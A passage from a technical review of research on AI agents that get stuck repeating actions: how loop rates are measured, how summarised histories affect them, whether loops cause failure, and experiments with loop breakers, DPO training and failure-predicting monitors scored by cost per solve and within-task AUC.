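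The paper also concludes that larger models within a family consistently loop less, but its own results include an exception. From the 4-billion-parameter to the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the loop ratio falls from 36.7% to 5.7% on shopping and from 15.8% to 1.0% on blocks, but rises from 32.0% to 37.7% on FrozenLake. Extra reasoning also has mixed effects. The reasoning version of Phi-4 has a lower ratio than Phi-4 on FrozenLake (1.4% compared with 24.3%) but a higher one on shopping (35.7% compared with 2.6%). A model's loop ratio in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

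Loop percentages also depend on whether they count runs or actions. In the same trajectories from Qwen3-8B with its full history, exact loops occur in 28.6% of runs but make up only 6.6% of actions. A run that needlessly checks something a second time also counts the same in a per-run rate as a run that spends 20 steps on one refused command.

### Shortened histories

Chen and colleagues tested how replacing older messages with a summary affects repetition. They used 300 CodeGym tasks, with at most 30 turns per run. When the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions and the six most recent messages, and the model summarised everything in between. The summary prompt included an instruction to preserve the actions taken and their exact results.

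Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. Its loop rate rose to 51.0% when the harness summarised at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. Most other models also looped more with summaries:

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
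| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, and the change for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is too small to mean much in 300 runs. Chen and colleagues also report a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they compare all its full-history runs with only the summarised runs long enough to need a summary, and long runs loop more anyway. Over all 300 tasks, the increase is 1.6-fold.

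The summarisation thresholds were also very low. The Gemini models summarised at 1,400 tokens because their runs were too short to reach a higher limit. Inspect waits until the context window is nearly full, which for a current model usually means a far longer history. The experiment shows that losing history can increase repetition, but not how much repetition a typical harness would add.

To find out why summaries have this effect, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, with and without the record of the latest completed call and its result, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

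Only the record differed between the two versions, so removing it caused the extra repetition. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of runs that looped with runs that didn't. The exact wording of the record made little difference. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the action in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither.

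Summaries may usually have a smaller effect than they did in this test, because the test removes the latest call, which the harness would normally have kept among the six most recent messages. Without that call, the agent is roughly where it was when it first chose it, so choosing it again is reasonable. The test measures only the next action, so it doesn't show that repetition makes runs fail.

It also doesn't show that a complete record would prevent loops. Qwen3-8B had one in the full-history runs and still looped in 29.0% of them. Small risks add up over a run, so an agent with a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps would do so at least once in 1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 33% of runs. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions did little better than ordinary ones, with loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%.

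Chen and colleagues split the summarised runs by what the agent repeated. In 25.2% of all runs, it repeated at least one call that was still verbatim in its context, which is close to the rate with full history. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. This second group accounts for most of the increase over full history, but "loop" is a slightly misleading name for it. The repeated call adds nothing to the trajectory, but it may recover a result that the summary lost. Such repetition is better treated as a memory problem, which is a different fault from repeating a call whose result the agent can still read.

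Access to more history can help or hurt an agent, depending on the task. *TIDE* compared agents with and without access to their earlier steps. Several open models did better on FrozenLake without them, perhaps because the current grid already shows everything the agent needs and old steps only distract it. In shopping, where the agent has to remember what it has seen, the history helped, and most of the benefit came from the last five turns.

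### Whether loops cause failure

Runs that loop fail more often. Chen and colleagues found this in all six models they compared, each with summarised history:

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
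| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

Loops may cause some of these failures. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 looping actions within a limit of 30 turns, which left fewer turns for the task. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, or agents might start to repeat themselves only after they had run out of other approaches.

Run length alone could produce part of the gap. With summarised history, looping actions made up 4.1% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. A run that succeeds early never reaches the steps where loops are common. In the joint testing exercise, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, so the failed runs had far more opportunities to repeat something.

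Chen and colleagues also compared the odds of failure, meaning the number of failures per success, for different kinds of repetition in runs with full history. The odds were 1.62 times as high in runs with exact loops, equivalent to failure rates of roughly 75% with a loop and 65% without. They were 2.00 times as high in runs with repeated calls that returned something new. If wasted steps were the main reason for the link between repetition and failure, exact loops should be the worse sign, because they return nothing new. The result fits better with difficult tasks that make agents check things repeatedly, sometimes usefully.

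Model E repeated itself more than twice as often as Model F, yet it tended to solve more tasks. A higher loop rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. The two models differ in many ways, though, so this comparison doesn't show that repetition is harmless.

A language model scanned the exercise's transcripts for the easier benchmark and found repetition much more often on hard tasks. The evaluators defined a hard task as one that agents passed less than half the time, so hard tasks have a higher share of failed runs by definition. The finding therefore partly restates the link between repetition and failure, and it is limited evidence that difficulty causes both.

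The same scan points to a more specific common cause. It found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. In one task, the agents had to download a file, but the virtual machine couldn't find the server. All 20 attempts failed, although the evaluators could open the file in an ordinary browser. An agent in that position may well retry the download several times and then fail, and the cause of both is the broken connection. (The exercise's report notes that more capable models might have found a way around such faults.)

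On desktop tasks, *TIDE* reports very large differences between runs with and without loops. It scores agents by the average share of tasks they have solved over the course of the step budget, so early successes count for more:

AUV = (1 / *t*max) × Σ (*P*ₜ + *P*ₜ₊₁) / 2

Here *P*ₜ is the share of tasks solved by step *t*, and *t*max is the number of steps in the budget. With the measure multiplied by 100, UI-TARS-72B-DPO scores 5.3 on runs with loops and 26.3 on runs without, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 6.9 and 9.0. The measure exaggerates the harm, because a looping run that succeeds later scores lower than a loop-free run that succeeds early. *TIDE* also reports that about half of most agents' looping actions were clicks, and suggests that the agents may have trouble hitting the right spot on the screen. That is plausible, but clicks may make up just as large a share of all actions,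 so the two shares would need to be compared.

Zenkri and Brock also tested false feedback in a simulation of their puzzle. GPT-4o chose a joint to move and then read whether it had moved. In some conditions, the simulation reported the opposite of the true result with a fixed probability. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of attempts. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved the puzzle in about 66% of attempts, 2.85 times as often. The share of attempts with a loop fell by roughly a quarter from about 80%, then rose again as more reports were false. Across groups of attempts, loops and success had a correlation of −0.69.

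A false report may break a loop by giving the agent something new to react to, since accurate reports about a joint that won't move are the same every time. Zenkri and Brock are right to call this only a candidate explanation, because the noise changed everything the agent believed about the puzzle, not just how often it repeated itself. Successful attempts also end sooner, which leaves fewer chances for a sequence to recur.

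The paper's definition of a loop adds to the doubt because it counts any repeated sequence of three actions. With four joints, there are only 4³ = 64 such sequences, and an attempt can last 20 steps. By a rough calculation, an agent that chose joints at random for all 20 steps would repeat a sequence in about 80% of attempts. A loop rate of 80% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was stuck in a pattern.

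A fairer comparison would use several attempts by one model at the same task and check whether the attempts that loop fail more often than those that don't. This would remove differences in task difficulty, and the joint testing exercise has the data for it, with ten attempts per task. The comparison still couldn't show whether a loop caused a run to fail or began after the run could no longer succeed. Testing that takes an experiment. In one, Chen and colleagues blocked Qwen3-8B's repeated calls, and its success rate barely changed.

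## Experiments in breaking loops

A harness can respond to a loop by refusing the repeated call, warning the agent, asking it to reflect, restoring an earlier state, handing the run to a stronger model or a person, or halting the run. A developer can also retrain the model to loop less. Researchers have tested most of these responses, though mostly on models well behind the frontier. Some tests used an alarm for likely failure instead of a loop detector.

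### Warnings, refusals, reflection and halts

Chen and colleagues tested several responses to loops on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. In one, the harness warned the model by adding a reminder to the conversation. In another, the model reflected on its work and criticised it before acting again. In a third, the harness refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. They also tried raising the model's temperature and training it on its own loops.

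| Response | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Warn | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Reflect | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refuse the repeated call | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Halt | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Raise temperature from 0 to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Train on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

None of the first four responses clearly changed the success rate. At a success rate of 25%, one pass through 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and most of the differences were smaller than that. Halting can't turn a failure into a success, so it can only lower the success rate. It saved 13% of the steps, and the success rate was 3.4 points lower, or about ten tasks.

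Chen and colleagues conclude that these controls don't break loops. The loop rate doesn't fairly measure warnings, reflection and halts, because they start only after a detector has fired, and by then the run normally already counts as looping. But warnings and reflection barely reduced the number of steps either, so the conclusion holds for them.

The 46.7% for refusals includes calls that the harness refused to run. Among calls that ran, the loop rate was 5.7%. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% when nothing stopped it. Refusing calls saved no tokens, because the model still had to write them out. It may also have withheld useful information, because about 30% of repeated calls in runs with no intervention returned something new, and the blocker would have returned the old result. Refusal still makes sense when running a call twice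 would do harm, such as sending the same payment again.

Blocking repeats worked much better in *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent, Jev, is a fast decision model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. When Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same observed state, the harness substituted Jev's next-best choice. Success rose from 39% to 62% on MapReader (a text navigation game), from 77.6% to 88.8% on ALFWorld's household tasks, and from 54% to 66% on a cooking game. One likely reason for the difference is that the substitution forces Jev to do something else and the rejected proposal doesn't use up a step, whereas Qwen3-8B can repeat a refused call and lose a turn each time.

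### Handing over

Yu and colleagues designed their system, LoopRoute, to bring in a larger model when Jev loops. The larger model takes at most two actions, then returns control. In one ALFWorld task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The larger model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

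The average success rate across seven helpers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, reached 98.6% on ALFWorld, 99.1% on MapReader and 84.1% on cooking. Substituting Jev's next-best action achieved 38% to 53% of these gains, so much of the benefit came from the helper's better choices rather than from ending the repetition. An ALFWorld task cost $0.05 with Astra as the helper and $0.46 with Astra in control throughout. Astra completed every cooking task when in control throughout, but 83% as a helper. Some cooking actions are irreversible, so Jev may have ruined a dish before the detector fired.

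Handing over to a person is common advice, but there is less evidence for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent unable to finish report its partial results, explain the obstacle, suggest a remedy such as supplying a missing password, and save its state so the work can resume. It reports no test of this advice. The handover also has to be accurate. Rossi's agent passed his case to a colleague with a note that gave the wrong order status.

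### Training on the agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, changes the model instead of the harness. They run the agent on training tasks and search the trajectories for looping actions. Each looping action becomes the rejected half of a pair. The chosen half is the first later action in the same run that is neither a looping action nor the same call as the rejected one. In the server-counting run, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the chosen one is marking the server as visited. Both halves share the history from just before the looping action, so the model learns to take the chosen action at that point instead of later.

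The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here *x* is the history, *y*⁺ the chosen action and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (0.05) sets how strongly the training responds to the difference. The loss falls as training raises the chosen action's probability relative to the looping one's.

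Finding these pairs only requires comparing calls and observations, without knowing whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs, 82.6% came from failed runs. But nothing checks whether the chosen action was good, and in one pair it was just submitting the answer "1".

The choice of training pairs affects how often an agent loops. On a separate set of 128 tasks, an agent trained on random pairs of actions from its own runs looped in 69.5% of tasks, compared with 5.5% for one trained on loop pairs.

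### Fewer steps without more successes

On the 300 tasks, training cut Qwen3-8B's steps by more than two-thirds and its tokens by 47%, but its success rate hardly changed. The loop rate fell partly because runs were shorter, but the trained agent also looped less at the same stage of a run. In steps six to ten, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

The actions the agent took instead of looping were less encouraging. Chen and colleagues took 250 points where the untrained agent had looped and let each version of the agent choose one action. Training lowered the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the agent was no more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. It submitted an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training.

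Chen and colleagues reply that answering early did no harm. On 164 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of these runs, taking an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent took 13.0 steps to reach the same success rate. The extra steps don't seem to have helped on these tasks. But some CodeGym tasks may take almost no work to pass, perhaps because their answers are easy to guess. Training with a higher learning rate produced an agent that averaged 1.6 steps per run and looped in 0.7% of runs. It still succeeded in 19.3% of runs, more than three-quarters of the original success rate.

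A low loop rate can thus mean that an agent has given up early. Chen and colleagues derive a limit for an agent that can't tell a repeat from a new action. Suppose each action it takes after the first summary has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If it averages no more than ε looping actions per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions after that summary. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the limit is two actions.

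Getting the same success rate at about half the cost helps anyone who pays by the token. But the result is evidence that loops were not the main reason Qwen3-8B failed. Success can also rise when loops do not become less common. Raising the temperature increased looping and slightly raised the success rate, although that difference could be chance. Training only on loop pairs from other environments left the CodeGym loop rate at 55.3% but raised success to 31.3%.

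Larger models did solve more tasks after training on their own loops:

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Summarising the history had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 9.0 points, and training recovered 7.1 of them. Training also helped when the model had its full history, raising success from 46.3% to 51.3%. A larger model may be able to use the turns it no longer wastes, while the 8B model often can't solve the task anyway. But the training also changes other behaviour, so these gains don't prove that loops caused the earlier failures. In two other environments, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider mix of loops repeated itself less, but its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8% in one and from 3.5% to 1.5% in the other.

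### Corrections that do harm

An interruption can also cause a run that was going well to fail. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested SWE-PRM, a method in which a second model checks a coding agent's run for errors and adds advice to the agent's prompt. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the second model. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs each, the advice raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

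Wang and colleagues suggest that advice disrupts the reasoning of strong agents. That is plausible, but advice didn't lower every strong agent's rate: a third model, Gemma4-31B, gained 0.8 points from a starting rate of 62.2%. The changes are also about as large as their uncertainty, which would be roughly three points if all runs were independent.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found much larger harm. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failure during a run, and it reached an AUC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. These are the success rates on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several sources:

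| Agent | No intervention | Undo and retry | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |

To explain such results, Vasudev and colleagues compare runs with and without intervention on the same tasks. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that become successes, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

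*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89.3% of the time, with *r* ≈ 12% and *d* ≈ 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 82%, so intervening should help, by 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 4.7 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warning raised success by 2.8 points.

These rates don't carry over to other tasks. With the same *r* and *d*, the formula would predict a drop of about 27 points for Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA, but the actual drop from undoing actions was only 2.3 points. Some runs would also have switched between success and failure if the agent had simply tried again. This inflates both *r* and *d*, although on average it doesn't bias the net change.

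Replacing the standard warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Timing seems to matter more than wording, since nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. A loop detector that waits for three identical steps can't intervene that early, so it would avoid much of this harm.

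Intervening could interrupt an agent that was about to recover. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web runs, including repeated actions that stalled progress. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps, so the paper recommends waiting when recovery is likely. Because the study used recorded runs, it can't show whether help would have resolved the other errors. An agent that recovers from one error may also still fail the task.

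### Tests on stronger models

None of these experiments tests a loop breaker on a current frontier model; GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 appear only as Jev's helpers. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) provides the closest evidence, measuring how often models escape loops without help while navigating from one Wikipedia page to another. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time and recovered in 62% of those cases. On hard tasks, the best recovery rates were 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Gemini 3 Pro. Strong models of that generation still got stuck, but a loop breaker would help only if they could have solved the task another way.

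*Wink* (Nanda, 2026) describes a system, tested at Meta, that watches working programmers' coding agents and sends them corrective guidance when they loop, misuse tools or stray from instructions. Such problems occurred in about 30% of runs. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that Meta compared sessions with and without the system for 15 days. The guidance reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session and the number of times engineers had to step in. This is good evidence that mid-run messages can be useful in practice, but the comparison measured the effect of guidance on all these problems together, so the share due to breaking loops is unknown. Fewer interventions by engineers also doesn't necessarily mean better code.

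### Scores with and without a loop breaker

A loop breaker is part of the harness, so turning it on changes the system under test. The score then measures what a customer would get from the complete product, and testing whether the agent can recover on its own requires a run without the loop breaker. On MapReader, Jev scores 39% by itself and 100% with GPT-6 Astra's help, so reporting 100% as Jev's own ability would be misleading.

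A loop breaker can change which model scores higher, even when every agent uses the same one. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 beat Qwen3-8B by 7 points without intervention but lost to it by almost 17 when the harness undid suspect actions. Evaluators who compare models should publish scores with and without the breaker where they can. They should also state what triggers the breaker, what it does and how often it fired, and include any helper's cost in the total.

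Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks before using it. If 50 tasks are each run once with the intervention and once without, and about half the runs succeed, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points. A trial of that size would probably reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but not the gains or losses of a few points that most of these experiments found.

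## Stopping runs that are predicted to fail

A loop detector misses any run that fails without repeating itself. Several research groups have trained small models, called monitors, to predict failure from a run's steps so far, so that the harness can stop the run early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935 for three frontier models, and developers repeat such passes whenever they change an agent. Two groups report that monitors save money, but two other studies find that monitors mostly detect difficult tasks, which is less useful than detecting a bad attempt.

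### Replaying finished runs

Researchers usually test these monitors by replaying finished trajectories. They give the monitor each trajectory up to a checkpoint, such as the fifth step, and it scores the risk of failure. If the score reaches a threshold, they treat the run as stopped there and count only the compute used up to that point. Otherwise they move on to the next checkpoint. They then add up the compute saved and count the successful runs that would have been stopped.

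*Done, But Still Working* (2026) gives three conditions under which replaying a stopping rule on recorded runs produces the same result, on average, as stopping runs live. The record must contain everything the rule needs, the rule may use only what had happened by the checkpoint, and the rule must not affect the agent before stopping the run. Some studies break the second condition by placing checkpoints at a fixed share of a run's length, which is unknown until the run ends. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one monitor had an AUC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through runs, but 0.566 at a fixed turn by which it had received about as much input.

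A rule that saves tokens can still be a bad deal if it also stops successful runs. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measure both effects with the cost per retained solve:

CPS = Σ(*C* + *M*) / *S*

Here *C* is what a run costs until it ends or the rule stops it, *M* is the cost of monitoring it, and *S* is the number of successful runs that the rule lets finish. Take 100 invented runs that cost $1 each, 60 of them successful. Monitoring all of them costs $2, and the monitor stops 20 failures and some successes, each halfway through:

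| | No monitor | 3 successes stopped | 9 successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the runs | $100 | $88.50 | $85.50 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Successes kept | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Cost per solve | $1.67 | $1.59 | $1.72 |
| Change | | −4.7% | +2.9% |

The last column has the lowest total bill but the highest cost per solve. If *g* is the share of execution cost that stopping avoids, *m* the monitoring cost as a share of the original execution cost, and *r* the share of successes lost, then the new cost per solve divided by the old one is

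(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

The monitor is worth using only if *g* > *m* + *r*. This holds when three successes are lost (11.5% > 2% + 5%) but not when nine are lost (14.5% < 2% + 15%).

### StopLoss

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GPT models' runs on 4,867 coding tasks. Each training example contains the step number and the three most recent actions with their results. The example is labelled by how the run ended, so a sensible early step from a failed run is still labelled a failure. During a new run, the five copies check progress at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and StopLoss averages the probabilities they assign to the label "ABORT".

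To set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, Liang and colleagues took 90 successful runs on other tasks and found the highest score that each received at any check. The highest score is what matters, because a single score above the threshold ends the run. They then chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of these runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they used 74 of its own successful runs. They replayed both agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro:

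| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solve | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 303 of 306 | 6 of 119 |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 326 of 326 | 0 of 99 |
| Pro subset, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 104 of 144 | 30 of 69 |
| Pro subset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 98 of 107 | 21 of 106 |

Stopping runs saved 4.5% and kept 99.0% of successes, but this result comes from only nine stopped runs. The saving also depends on prices, because Liang and colleagues charge the full rate for text that the agent rereads at every step, and providers often discount that text. If discounts cut the agent's costs to about a quarter while the monitor's costs stayed the same, the saving would disappear.

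On the Pro subset, StopLoss kept only 72.2% of Luna's successes and stopped more successes (40) than failures (30). The cost per solve still fell, because spending fell more (about 45%) than successes did (28%). The published figures imply that all 213 runs cost about $23.50, so StopLoss saved about $10.60 but lost 40 working fixes, or about 27 cents per lost fix. Few people who need a bug fixed would accept that trade. *Done, But Still Working* avoids this problem by giving each solved task a value in the same units as cost.

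The threshold was meant to stop 5% of successful runs but stopped 28%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Pro's longer runs gave scores more chances to cross it, but length alone probably explains little of the gap, because the median successful run took 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of one check. The scores must also have shifted, and a developer who moved the monitor to new tasks would not notice the shift without letting some flagged runs finish.

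Liang and colleagues also had large models judge the same three-step windows. Claude Opus 5 ranked Sonnet's runs on Verified far better than StopLoss did, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.561. (They calculate AUC among checks at which similar amounts had been spent, so that a monitor gets little credit for knowing that long runs tend to fail.) But Opus 5 cost about 8 cents a check, over 300 times as much as StopLoss. It avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, spent 44.9% on monitoring and lost 4.3% of successes:

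(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35

The best judge therefore raised the cost per solve by about 35%. But on the Pro subset, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive, the same judge lowered the cost per solve by 26.5% and kept 102 of 107 successes, four more than StopLoss.

### Restarting with the earlier edits

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, the source of the mid-run advice test described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained an even smaller monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the bug report and the last eight steps. They had run Qwen3.6-27B on each SWE-bench Verified task 11 times, and used 350 tasks for training and 100 for testing. They trained the monitor on the final outcomes and on tests of the unfinished code, which they recreated by replaying the agent's commands up to each step. Runs can last up to 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarm before step 20.

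They set the threshold to stop about 5% of successful runs and compared the monitor with a rule that looked only at the step count:

| Agent | Tokens saved by the monitor | Tokens saved by step count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.0% |

A rule based on step count alone achieves more than half of each saving. For Qwen3.6-27B, both rules lose about 4.8% of successes. After accounting for that loss, the monitor lowers tokens per solve by about 16% and the step rule by about 7%. A developer can set up the step rule in an afternoon, so the nine-point difference is a fairer measure of what the monitor adds than the full 16%. Wang and colleagues also chose their thresholds using scores from the test runs. A cross-check that used separate runs for choosing thresholds and for testing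 gave similar results, but it used the same benchmark, so it can't rule out a shift like the one that affected StopLoss on Pro.

A stopped run may contain useful work. Wang and colleagues' restart method gives the new attempt a tool for viewing, applying or removing the earlier edits, but no memory of the old conversation. The edits are switched off at first, and the instructions include a warning that they may be wrong. To avoid saving half an edit, the harness lets the old run continue after the alarm until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another.

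A looser threshold stopped 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 test runs. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Without stopping, the agent succeeded in 66.6% of runs.

| New attempt | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| With the earlier edits | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

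Starting from scratch rescued about as many runs as it ruined. Carrying edits over helped mostly when a run had been stopped by mistake, because a run that was about to succeed often already contained the right fix. The 5.2-point gain over no stopping has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points. Carrying edits over also beat starting from scratch with the other two agents, but by margins that could be due to chance. The method produces more successes but does not save money, since tokens per solve rose by about a third for Qwen3.6-27B.

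### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the main objection to failure prediction with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a monitor uses no information from the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Its AUC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail, because it gives all ten attempts at a task the same score.

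The *within-task AUC* avoids this problem by comparing only successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task:

within-task AUC = Σ *n*ₜ / Σ *s*ₜ*f*ₜ

For task *t*, *s*ₜ and *f*ₜ are the numbers of successes and failures, and *n*ₜ is the number of success-failure pairs that the monitor ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The monitor in the Django example scores 0.50, the same as guessing. An ordinary AUC hardly reflects this weakness. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.9% of the pairs it compares came from different tasks or different agents. On one collection, predicting failure from only the failure rate of each task and agent gave an ordinary AUC of 0.945.

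Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, applied the within-task measure to 147,002 public runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and harness. They tested simple counts of actions, text embeddings, models trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, and a version of Wang and colleagues' monitor. After 20,000 tokens, the neural monitor had a within-task AUC of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). The other methods also stayed close to 0.50 on both easy and hard tasks.

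In the largest collection, the agent had run a test by that point in 88% of runs but had edited code in only 33%. The within-task AUC there rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of the runs were still going at 60,000, so stopping the failing ones then would save less. Even the overlap between the agent's final edits and the correct fix reached an AUC of only 0.62.

Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated restarts by replaying recorded attempts under a token budget shared between the stopped run and the new attempt. If the rule stops a run at 20,000 tokens under a budget of 75,000, the new attempt counts as a success only if the recorded attempt succeeded within the remaining 55,000. For one agent, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks at an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the half with the worst scores solved 20.7% at 69,900 tokens.

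The monitor's restarts did beat random restarts for that agent, by 1.98 percentage points. To explain this, let *v* be the expected gain from restarting a run and *D* the difference between the monitor's and the random rule's chances of stopping it. With *n*ₜ running attempts at task *t*, *N* attempts in all and bars for averages within a task, the difference between the two success rates is

(1/*N*) Σₜ *n*ₜ*D̄*ₜ*v̄*ₜ + (1/*N*) Σₜ Σᵢ (*D*ᵢ − *D̄*ₜ)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*ₜ)

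The first sum is the gain from choosing which tasks to stop, and the second is the gain from stopping the worse attempts at a task. The first accounts for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The monitor mostly avoided interrupting easy tasks that the agent was about to solve. In two of the other three combinations, the monitor did worse than random restarts.

Across 224 settings, continuing beat restarting in 216 and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting solved a negligible 0.003 points more and used 376 extra tokens per task. This count slightly overstates the result, because half of the settings use random restarts, and budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens leave too little for nearly any new attempt to finish. Continuing still won in 55 of the 56 settings that used the monitor with a larger budget. Wang and colleagues' results agree, since their restarts from scratch gained only 0.2 points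 and used 18% more tokens.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other monitors, including ones that read the agent's internal activations. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share an author and a collection of 67,074 runs. But the second study found exceptions. On runs by older Llama models, the within-task AUC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Across 17 models in another collection, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Weak agents seem to fail in more recognisable ways, so a monitor that works on them may stop working when the agent's model is upgraded.

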